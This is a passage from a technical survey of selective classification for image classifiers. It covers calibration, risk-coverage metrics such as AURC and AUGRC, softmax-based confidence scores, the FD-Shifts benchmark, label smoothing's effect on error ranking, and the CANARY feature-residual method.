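Rabanser attributes such swaps to extremely small differences between the top two raw scores. I wouldn't rely on that argument, because the swap in the example doesn't require such a small difference. The CIFAR-100 experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. For each method, the table gives the average gap and then the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both.

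| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. With self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, the network was much worse calibrated than with temperature scaling but had a smaller gap. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions, so their smaller gaps may not come from better ranking alone.

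What does limit ranking regret is a good estimate of r(x) for each individual input. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), which deals with finding errors in databases of facts, proves a bound for this. If every estimate is within ε of the true error probability, then ranking by the estimates at coverage q raises selective risk by at most

2ε × min(q, 1 − q) / q.

If the estimates are within 5 percentage points of the true values, the regret is at most 1.1 points at 90% coverage and 10 points at 50%. The bound is tighter at high coverage because the rule rejects few inputs, so it can wrongly swap only a few with accepted ones. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a small ε, since errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group of similar scores.

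Calibration still matters for applying a cost rule, because Chow's threshold is a probability. Suppose an overconfident network ranks the four groups correctly but reports a 4% chance of error for group C when the true chance is 8%. A 5% threshold now accepts group C, and the total cost rises from 15,500 to 18,500. Recalibrating the scores would fix this without changing the ranking.

A developer with labeled data can avoid the problem by trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest measured loss. But that threshold is right only for the losses assigned to mistakes and reviews when it was chosen. Calibrated scores let the operator change the threshold when reviewers become busier, or use a different one when a mistake would be more dangerous for the patient.

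Chow's rule doesn't need probabilities that are accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold an input falls. If the rule accepts a label above 80%, it accepts the label whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. The paper uses this to design classifiers that learn the accept-or-reject decision without estimating the probabilities.

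Miscalibration that differs between classes also damages the ranking. If a network is overconfident about 9s but not about 4s, a 9 predicted with 95% confidence is more likely to be wrong than a 4 predicted with the same confidence, and a single threshold accepts too many predicted 9s. The 2000 paper *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

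## Measuring the trade-off between errors and coverage

Chow's rule sets a threshold using the known losses from a mistake and from a review. Researchers who compare confidence scores usually don't know these losses for the eventual user, so they draw a risk-coverage curve, which shows the trade-off at every threshold.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts the test predictions from most to least confident. The researcher accepts only the top prediction and records the error rate, then accepts the top two, and continues to the end of the list. Each step gives one point, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. When several predictions have the same score, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) averages over their possible orders, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which they were stored.

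Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. One confidence score ranks the errors 1st and 10th (the split ranking), and another ranks them 5th and 6th (the middle ranking).

| Coverage | Split ranking: accepted errors | Selective risk | Middle ranking: accepted errors | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% |
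| 40% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 33.3% |
| 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | 11.1% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 100% | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| Average | 1.1 | 30.3% | 1.1 | 14.9% |

The split ranking is much worse at low coverage because its most confident prediction is wrong. It is better from 60% to 90% coverage, where it accepts one error and the other ranking accepts two.

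### Four summary numbers

Four measures reduce such results to a single number:

| Measure | Question it answers | Split | Middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for failures | How often does a random correct prediction score higher than a random error? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | What is the selective risk, averaged over all coverages? | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| Excess AURC | How much of that average would a perfect ordering remove? | 0.272 | 0.118 |
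| AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve) | What is the silent failure rate, averaged over all coverages? | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other three. In the split ranking, all eight correct predictions outrank the error in 10th place and none outranks the error in 1st place, so AUROC is 8/16. In the middle ranking, four correct predictions outrank each error, so AUROC is again 8/16.

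Excess AURC is a classifier's AURC minus that of the perfect-ordering curve, which is 0.031 here. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) says researchers can apply it across models. But Traub and colleagues reject it as a pure measure of ranking because it still depends on the classifier's accuracy.

### The weight of a confident error

AURC differs between the two rankings because of how much weight it gives to the error in 1st place. An error at rank t is among the accepted predictions at every coverage from t onward. When the system accepts k of n predictions, that error adds 1/k to selective risk but only 1/n to the silent failure rate. Averaging over all coverages gives its contribution to each area:

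- AURC: (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n) / n;
- AUGRC: (n − t + 1) / n².

| Rank of the error | Adds to AURC | Adds to AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Together, the errors at ranks 1 and 10 add 0.303 to AURC, and those at ranks 5 and 6 add 0.149. Each pair adds 0.11 to AUGRC.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight AURC gives each error when data are unlimited. If a share u of all inputs ranks at or above an error, its weight is −ln(u) times the average. The multiplier is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the edge of the top 1%, and it grows without limit toward the top. The AUGRC weight falls linearly from twice the average at the top to zero at the bottom.

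### How AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking

Traub and colleagues, who introduced AUGRC, show that it depends only on accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

The formula gives the probability that a randomly drawn input is both misclassified and accepted when the threshold is the score of another randomly drawn input. The first term covers the case where the threshold input is classified correctly but scores lower than the misclassified one. The second term covers the case where both are misclassified, and there the threshold input scores lower half the time.

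A classifier with an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.00475 + 0.00125 = 0.006, or six silent failures per 1,000 inputs on average over all coverages. Raising AUROC to 0.92 would lower AUGRC to 0.0051. Raising accuracy to 0.96 instead would lower it to 0.0046, so in this case one point of accuracy reduces AUGRC more than two points of AUROC.

### Whether confident errors should count extra

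Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Some of these changes probably matter little in practice. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the five best scores all had between 3.38 and 3.43 silent failures per 1,000 inputs.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a system had higher accuracy and better AUROC than another but worse AURC, because it made a few very confident errors. Only four of its 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of predictions, but they were enough to raise its AURC above the other system's. The most confident errors of both systems were on images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

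There is still a case for the extra weight, because no usable threshold removes a confident error. Rejecting the top error in the split ranking would mean rejecting every prediction. Gogulapati's experiment shows how much damage such errors can do. He trained one network on CIFAR-10 and ranked its predictions by a combination of softmax probability and entropy. Adding a measure of feature distance raised AURC by 59%. At 90% coverage, accepted errors rose only from 282 to 286, so measuring risk there alone would have missed the increase from 8 to 34 at 50% coverage.

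*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) reports a similar case. Averaging two networks' probabilities did not significantly change accuracy compared with the better network alone, but it cut AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022. The share of images the system could accept before its first error rose from 18.3% to 72.8%. That share depends entirely on the position of the first error, so one wrong label among the 917 images could change it drastically.

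The argument about thresholds justifies counting a confident error at every coverage, as AUGRC already does, but not AURC's much steeper weighting. With 10,000 test inputs, 53% of the AURC weight on the top-ranked error comes from coverages of 1% or less, and 76% from coverages of 10% or less. Few people would deploy a system that answers so rarely. AUGRC also reflects the difference in Gogulapati's experiment. By the formula above, adding the distance measure raises AUGRC by 37%. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the coverage range if the rest is unrealistic.

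None of the four measures takes into account how harmful an error is. The averaged Pap smear system had a lower AURC than the single network, but it labeled 14 abnormal cells as normal, compared with 10 for the single network, and that difference could matter more to patients. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *UtilityBench* that two systems with the same number of errors and the same ordering get the same AURC, even if one system's errors are far more harmful.

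### Wrong labels in the test set

If the top-ranked "error" in the split ranking were a correct prediction with a wrong test label, correcting the label would raise AUROC from 0.5 to 1, lower AURC from 0.303 to 0.01, and lower AUGRC from 0.11 to 0.01.

Label errors can distort these measures even on large test sets. Gogulapati's softmax score had an AURC of 0.0086, and the formula gives an AUGRC of about 0.0076. If 50 of the 10,000 test images had wrong labels that made correct predictions look wrong, and these images were spread evenly over the ranking, they would add 0.005 to AURC (58%) and 0.0025 to AUGRC (33%). They would also keep the measured selective risk at or above about 0.5% at every threshold, however good the score. Label errors can also hide failures, because a network trained on similar mistakes may repeat them and be marked correct.

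Some images are ambiguous rather than mislabeled. If a picture could show either a cat or a dog, 99% confidence in "cat" is too high, even if the label is debatable. Confident errors in general therefore still matter, but the CIFAR-10 finding is a reason to inspect the most confident ones by hand and correct the labels that are clearly wrong. This takes little time because there are so few.

### How AUROC can rise when a classifier gets worse

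If the classifier in the middle ranking also gets its 9th and 10th predictions wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, but AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.83 because all the remaining correct predictions outrank the two new errors. The system accepts the same errors as before up to 80% coverage and more errors beyond that, so it is not better at any threshold.

Methods that change how the classifier is trained run this risk. In the example, AURC worsens from 0.149 to 0.180 and AUGRC from 0.11 to 0.14. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) chose AURC because it was the only measure in the comparison that reflected both the quality of the predictions and their ranking. AUGRC also reflects both, and it always improves if either accuracy or AUROC improves while the other stays the same.

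### Estimates from limited data

The method of calculating the area can affect the result. For the ten predictions, the AUGRC formula gives 0.10, while the average in the table gives 0.11. Kuboyama (2026) explains the difference in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* The table's average uses the value at the end of each step. Joining the points with straight lines gives a result that is lower by the error rate divided by 2n, here 0.2/20 = 0.01. For 10,000 inputs and a 5% error rate, the difference is 0.0000025, but Kuboyama notes that it can still reverse a close comparison.

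Sampling error is usually a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues calculated AURC on samples of 8 to 1,024 inputs. The usual estimate is generally slightly biased, but it came closer to the value for the whole test set as the samples grew. They prove that its error for a sample of n inputs shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), so quadrupling a sample of 1,000 cuts this bound by about 45%. AURC gives the most weight to the most confident predictions, and the estimates of those weights are the least certain.

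Researchers often use the bootstrap to check whether a difference between two scores is larger than chance would produce. They repeatedly resample the test set with replacement, keeping its size the same, and recalculate both scores' results each time. In Gogulapati's experiment, entropy had an AUROC 0.0003 higher than the softmax probability, with a 95% interval from −0.00002 to 0.0007, so the difference could be due to chance. Adding feature distance lowered AUROC by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also found that bias-corrected bootstrap intervals contained the true AUC more often than the percentile intervals Gogulapati used.

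Kuboyama asked how many labels a researcher needs to settle the choice between scores. In ten comparisons on CIFAR images, three simple scores ranked the same network's predictions. Establishing which score had the lowest AUGRC on the full set took between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 labels. Finding a score within 0.0005 of the best took 50% to 67%. This standard is strict because it allows the unread labels to take any values, but the results show how easily a different score could come out best on a small test set.

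### What to report at an operating point

A report on a deployed system should give the five measures at the system's threshold, each with a confidence interval. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method, to the earlier results for the classifier with 500 errors on 10,000 inputs. The last column shows the intervals for a test set with the same rates but a tenth the size.

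| Measure | Estimate | Interval, 10,000 inputs | Interval, 1,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 90% | 89.4–90.6% | 88.0–91.8% |
| Selective risk | 1.67% | 1.4–2.0% | 0.9–2.7% |
| Silent failure rate | 1.5% | 1.3–1.8% | 0.8–2.5% |
| Error detection rate | 70% | 66–74% | 55–82% |
| False rejection rate | 6.8% | 6.3–7.4% | 5.3–8.6% |

The error detection rate is the least certain because it depends only on the errors, and the smaller test set contains just 50. The report should therefore give counts as well as percentages. It should also state the threshold and how the developer chose it. If the developer chose the threshold because it gave good results on the same test data, the estimates will tend to be too favorable, and the intervals won't account for this bias.

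Very few predictions may remain at a high confidence threshold. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often a model was wrong when its confidence was at least 0.9. The error rate was 3.9% across 848 answers on one set of biology questions. It was 38.1% on questions about the scientific literature, but only 21 answers were that confident, and the interval around that rate ran from 21% to 59%.

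Some studies report both a summary of the whole risk-coverage curve and results at particular points on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests systems for retinal disease screening, reports the area under the curve (AURC), the selective risk at 90% coverage, and the highest coverage at which the measured risk is 5%. It calculates intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

A ranking with a better overall area can still be worse at the coverage in use. The middle ranking has half the AURC of the split ranking but twice the selective risk at 80% coverage, so a hospital that planned to accept 80% of predictions should choose the split ranking. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal in an experiment, where a method did well at coverages of 50% to 70% and had a good overall area, but was worse than its competitor at 80%. Many different curves have the same area,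 so nobody can calculate the number of silent failures at the threshold in use from an AURC or AUGRC alone.

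## Confidence scores computed from the trained model

Developers can get a confidence score without training anything new, because a trained classifier already computes several numbers that can serve as one. Suppose the digit classifier sees a hastily written 4 and outputs raw scores of 4.00 for "4", 3.08 for "9" and 0.44 for all the other digits, which we combine into a single class to keep the example small. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02.

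### Scores from a single output

In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities, z₁ and z₂ are the matching raw scores (logits), and m is the average raw score.

| Score | Formula | In the example | Needed at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | p₁ | 0.70 | Probabilities |
| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.42 | Probabilities |
| Entropy (lower means more confident) | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.68 | Probabilities |
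| DOCTOR score | Σ pₖ² | 0.57 | Probabilities |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | 0.92 | Raw scores |
| Maximum logit | z₁ | 4.00 | Raw scores |
| Normalized maximum logit | (z₁ − m) / N | 0.65 | Raw scores and a value for q |

In the last row, N = (Σ |zₖ − m|^q)^(1/q), which measures the overall size of the raw scores. Developers choose q using labeled examples, and the table uses q = 3. Every score here requires one run of the network and a little arithmetic.

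The DOCTOR score is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the softmax distribution agree. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) prove that if the softmax probabilities are exact, an input with a score of 0.57 has a chance of error between 1 − √0.57 and 1 − 0.57, or 25% and 43%. The bounds widen as the probabilities become less accurate. These bounds don't show that the score ranks errors better than the maximum softmax probability. Under the same assumption, subtracting that maximum from 1 gives the exact chance of error, which is 30% in this example. A variant alters the input slightly before scoring it, which requires access to the network's gradients.

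The four scores based on probabilities always produce the same ranking when there are only two labels, but they can disagree when there are more. The two predictions in the temperature-scaling example have probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.55, 0.449, 0.001). The maximum softmax probability and the margin rank the first as more confident, while entropy (0.95 against 0.70) and the DOCTOR score (0.44 against 0.50) rank the second as more confident. If the probabilities are accurate, the first prediction is wrong 40% of the time and the second 45%, so the maximum softmax probability ranks them correctly. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other labels, which has no bearing on whether the chosen label is right. Such disagreements can be rare in practice. For Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between maximum softmax probability and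 entropy rounded to 1.000.

### Scores from repeated runs and stored examples

Another approach is to check whether several networks, trained separately on the same task, agree. Such a group is called an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by switching off randomly chosen units on each run. Suppose two runs give the hurried 4 probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.50, 0.48, 0.02). Their average is again (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), with an entropy of 0.684. The entropies of the separate runs average 0.576. The difference, 0.108, is called the mutual information and measures how much the runs disagree. It would be zero if both runs had produced the average probabilities.

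An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation of one network, and dropout studies often use 30 to 50 runs. In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) found that ensembles were one of the two best options they tested at ImageNet scale. However, in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) cite evidence that ensembles help mainly because they are better classifiers.

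*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust score, which compares a prediction with nearby training examples. After removing outliers from each class, it divides the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. For an image classified as a 4, if the nearest 4 is 2 units away and the nearest other digit, a 9, is 3 units away, the score is 1.5. At run time, the system needs the stored training examples, usually as feature vectors, and a fast way to search them. Jiang and colleagues reported that the score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence, but later tests on large image classifiers gave a different result.

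### The softmax baseline

Systems were rejecting inputs based on logit margin as early as 1990. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested the maximum softmax probability on images, text and speech, after which this score became the usual baseline for neural networks. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 0.97 on MNIST digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100, and 0.82 with a simple classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

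The probabilities were badly inflated. On MNIST, the network gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 86%. The score still worked for detecting errors because correct predictions usually had higher probabilities.

### FD-Shifts

Researchers proposed many replacements for this baseline, but tested them in separate fields with different rivals and measures. Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare them under the same conditions. It trains classifiers on six datasets: CAMELYON (tissue slides), iWildCam (wildlife camera pictures), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into broad classes), CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It then tests them on five kinds of images:

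| Test images | Where they come from | Training datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | The ordinary test set | All six |
| New varieties of known classes | For example, a kind of ape missing from the training pictures of apes | CAMELYON, iWildCam, BREEDS, CIFAR-100 |
| Corrupted | 15 kinds of damage at 5 strengths | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
| Similar new classes | Classes held out of training, or the other CIFAR dataset | iWildCam, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
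| Very different new classes | An unrelated dataset | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |

The benchmark compares the maximum softmax probability, entropy, maximum logit and five scores from 50 dropout runs. It also includes Mahalanobis distance and three methods that train an extra confidence output, including ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers. The classifiers are convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. Most results are averages over five training runs.

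No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the range of failures. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) for the convolutional networks on familiar images.

| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax, averaged over dropout runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 62.7 | 90.2 | 52.6 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.21 | 11.7 | 7.79 |
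| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.59 | 6.38 | 5.23 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.85 | 5.49 | 4.75 |

The finding applies to the range as a whole, and the baselines lost in some tests. On CAMELYON, the trained score from Deep Gamblers had an AURC of 4.08, the best in the table, but on iWildCam its AURC was 101. Novelty scores such as the maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance did best mainly on new classes that were very different from the training classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the vision transformer had an AURC of 16.0 with Mahalanobis distance and 9.8 with the maximum softmax probability.

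The improvements in the dropout column may partly reflect higher accuracy, since AURC also depends on accuracy and training with dropout made some of the classifiers more accurate. With the vision transformer on iWildCam, dropout worsened AURC from 86 to 113. The benchmark also tested the common idea that mutual information reveals unfamiliar inputs while the average entropy of the runs reveals ambiguous ones. Average entropy was usually better on familiar images, but mutual information showed no matching advantage on shifted ones.

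### How rounding destroys the ranking

Jaeger and colleagues found that storing raw scores in 16-bit format to save disk space made the softmax baseline much worse. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a probability close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. This happens once the top raw score leads the others by about 17 in the usual 32-bit format, or by about 8 in 16-bit format. All such predictions, including any wrong ones, then get the same confidence score.

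The standard 32-bit format turned out to be a problem too, mainly for the vision transformers, which produce very confident outputs:

| Classifier and dataset | Predictions rounded to exactly 1 (32-bit) | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 0.901 | 0.903 |
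| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

With 82% of predictions tied at the top, no threshold can give a coverage between zero and 82%. The AURC of the CIFAR-10 transformer was 3.48 in 32-bit format and 0.95 in 64-bit format (both multiplied by 1,000), a far bigger difference than most proposed scores achieve. A new score may therefore beat a 32-bit softmax baseline only because rounding made the baseline worse. Converting the raw scores to 64-bit before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first, fixes this problem. The logit margin avoids it because it doesn't use the softmax.

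### Accurate classifiers with poor rankings

The maximum softmax probability is a strong baseline on average, but it is a bad score for some networks. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, applied it to 523 published ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on its most confident 47% of images. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach 95% at any coverage. A small transformer with lower overall accuracy than EfficientNet-V2-XL exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so it would have been the better choice for anyone who needed 95% accuracy.

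Networks trained to imitate the outputs of another network usually ranked their errors better, even when the network they imitated ranked its own badly. Galil and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also found that dropout consistently made the ranking worse, which conflicts with the gains reported in FD-Shifts. This may partly be because they used entropy as the dropout score and compared it with the ordinary softmax probability, but entropy over dropout runs also did well on most of the FD-Shifts datasets. At present, dropout needs to be tested on each network because it doesn't reliably help.

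Temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of the 523 networks, whereas it made little difference in the CIFAR-100 experiments. The networks that benefited usually had temperatures below 1, meaning they had been underconfident. On ImageNet, such a network can spread a lot of probability over hundreds of unlikely labels. This amount varies between images, which disturbs the ranking of images by their largest probability.

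Cattelan and Silva tried to repair these rankings using only the raw scores. They tested more than 20 methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers, tuning each on 5,000 images and evaluating it on the other 45,000. They measured excess AURC as a share of what random ordering would give, so 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 (an older network) |
| --- | --- | --- |
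| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Same, with temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Same, with temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| DOCTOR score | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalization reduced EfficientNet's figure by 62% and let it reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage. With the softmax score, it couldn't reach that error rate at any coverage. Normalization made VGG16 slightly worse. Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably, and none of the methods helped the other 26. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend keeping the softmax score unless another score does better on a labeled sample. Fewer than 500 images were enough to tune the normalized score on ImageNet. After the methods were applied, accuracy almost completely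 determined which networks had the best AURC.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting failures. It cites a benchmark on medical images where no score was best in all settings.

### Label smoothing

One likely cause of the poor rankings is label smoothing, a common way to make classifiers slightly more accurate. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label toward 1. With label smoothing, the target is lower. For 1,000 classes and a smoothing level α of 0.1, it is 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each of the others.

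In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in α, using ImageNet for image classification and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, for labeling every pixel. Smoothing often reduced the overall error rate a little, but it made selective risk worse at lower coverage, and more smoothing did more damage. At a required selective risk of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, an ordinary network and a smoothed one both mistook part of a sidewalk for road. The smoothed network was extremely confident about those pixels, while the ordinary one was much less certain.

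The explanation comes from the gradients used in training. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the raw score of the predicted label, with a strength of

α × (1 − P_error − 1/K),

where P_error is the true chance that the prediction is wrong and K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the push is 0.098 for a prediction with a 2% chance of error and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Training therefore lowers the scores of good predictions more than those of bad ones. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, because smoothing lowers all the targets in the same order. The damage arises because real networks fit some images better than others.

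Xia and colleagues also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10%. Without smoothing, 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches were errors. With smoothing at α = 0.3, these error rates were 3.8% and 27.4%.

Normalizing the logits largely restored selective prediction in networks trained with label smoothing and did little for other networks. In the smoothed networks, a wrong prediction tends to have a larger top logit than a correct one with the same softmax probability, so normalization lowers the wrong prediction's score. The proof behind this explanation assumes that the same amount is added to every logit, and subtracting the average logit would cancel that shift. The experiments support normalization better than the proof does. A developer who downloads a network should still find out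 whether it was trained with label smoothing, although papers on ImageNet often omit this.

### Errors made with high confidence

These repairs all work on the classifier's output, so they can't detect a wrong prediction whose output looks just like that of a correct one. A system needs information beyond its confidence score to catch such an error at a usable threshold.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, look for signs of misclassification in the classifier's features. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 computes 768 features for each image, and the maximum softmax probability reduces them to one number. Around any given image, that number changes fastest along one direction in feature space. Small changes in the 767 independent directions at right angles to it leave the number almost unchanged.

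This is true of any smooth single-number score, even a perfect estimate of the chance of error. It shows only that features could contain additional information, and Shin and Kim accept that experiments must establish whether they do. In their experiments, most feature distances repeated information already in the softmax score. Measuring distance within the predicted class instead of across all classes raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the softmax score.

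Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the main directions of variation before measuring distance:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the classifier labels correctly, and find the 512 directions in which these features vary most.
2. For a new image, subtract the average features and remove those 512 directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 dimensions.
3. Measure the distance from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbor among the correctly labeled training images of the predicted class.
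4. Convert the distance and the softmax score into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. Higher values mean a more typical residual and a more confident output.
5. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on ordinary validation images.

Suppose w is 0.95. A prediction with s_m = 0.60 but a very unusual residual, s_r = 0.02, gets a score of −0.681. One with s_m = 0.50 and s_r = 0.70 gets −0.676. CANARY therefore rejects the first prediction before the second, whereas the softmax score alone would do the opposite.

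Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, for 385 tests in all. Seventy-five of the conditions were corruptions of ImageNet pictures (15 kinds at 5 strengths), one was a set of unusually difficult photographs, and one was a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or improved the softmax score's excess AURC in 382 tests and its AUROC in 379. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.0002. In 308 tests, CANARY had the lowest excess AURC of the 20 scores compared.

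| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Softmax AUROC, shifted images | CANARY AUROC, shifted images | Weight w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

The gains are small where the softmax score is already good. For ViT-B/16, AUROC rises by 0.08 percentage points, and the average silent failure rate over all thresholds falls from 98.2 to 98.0 per 1,000 inputs. For EfficientNet-B4, that rate falls from 155.3 to 153.3. A second ViT-B/16, with different fine-tuning and a worse softmax ranking, gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the benefit.

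CANARY is reliable partly because of its design. A weight of 1 would restore the softmax ranking, and the tuned weights stay close to 1 when the residual adds little. Scores without this built-in link to the softmax ranking did worse. The trust score matched or beat the softmax score's AUROC in only 17 of the 385 conditions, and the DOCTOR score did so in 59. The trust score fell short by up to 0.133. Gogulapati's experiment with feature distance shows that combining scores can also do harm.

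All 385 conditions use shifted images, so they aren't direct evidence about in-distribution errors. The softmax ranking is already better on ordinary images, and the pattern in the table suggests a smaller gain there. The extra memory and time needed at run time are modest. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image adds about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card.

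Other methods use more of the network. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, by Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), groups the activity in several layers into clusters and finds which labels usually go with each cluster. The score measures how closely an input's pattern across layers matches the pattern typical of its predicted class. They report better results than existing methods on two networks.

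CANARY can't detect a confident error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. This can happen with novel images, like the dogs that resembled cats, and also with familiar ones if the network represents two of its classes in nearly the same way.

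## Models trained to predict another model's errors

The scores described so far come from fixed formulas, but a failure predictor learns from examples that a particular classifier got right or wrong. It can therefore detect weaknesses that the formulas weren't designed to detect, such as misreading 9s with open loops. Some developers finish the classifier first and then train a separate model to predict its errors, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Others train the classifier and the reject rule together, which also changes the classifier.

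### ConfidNet

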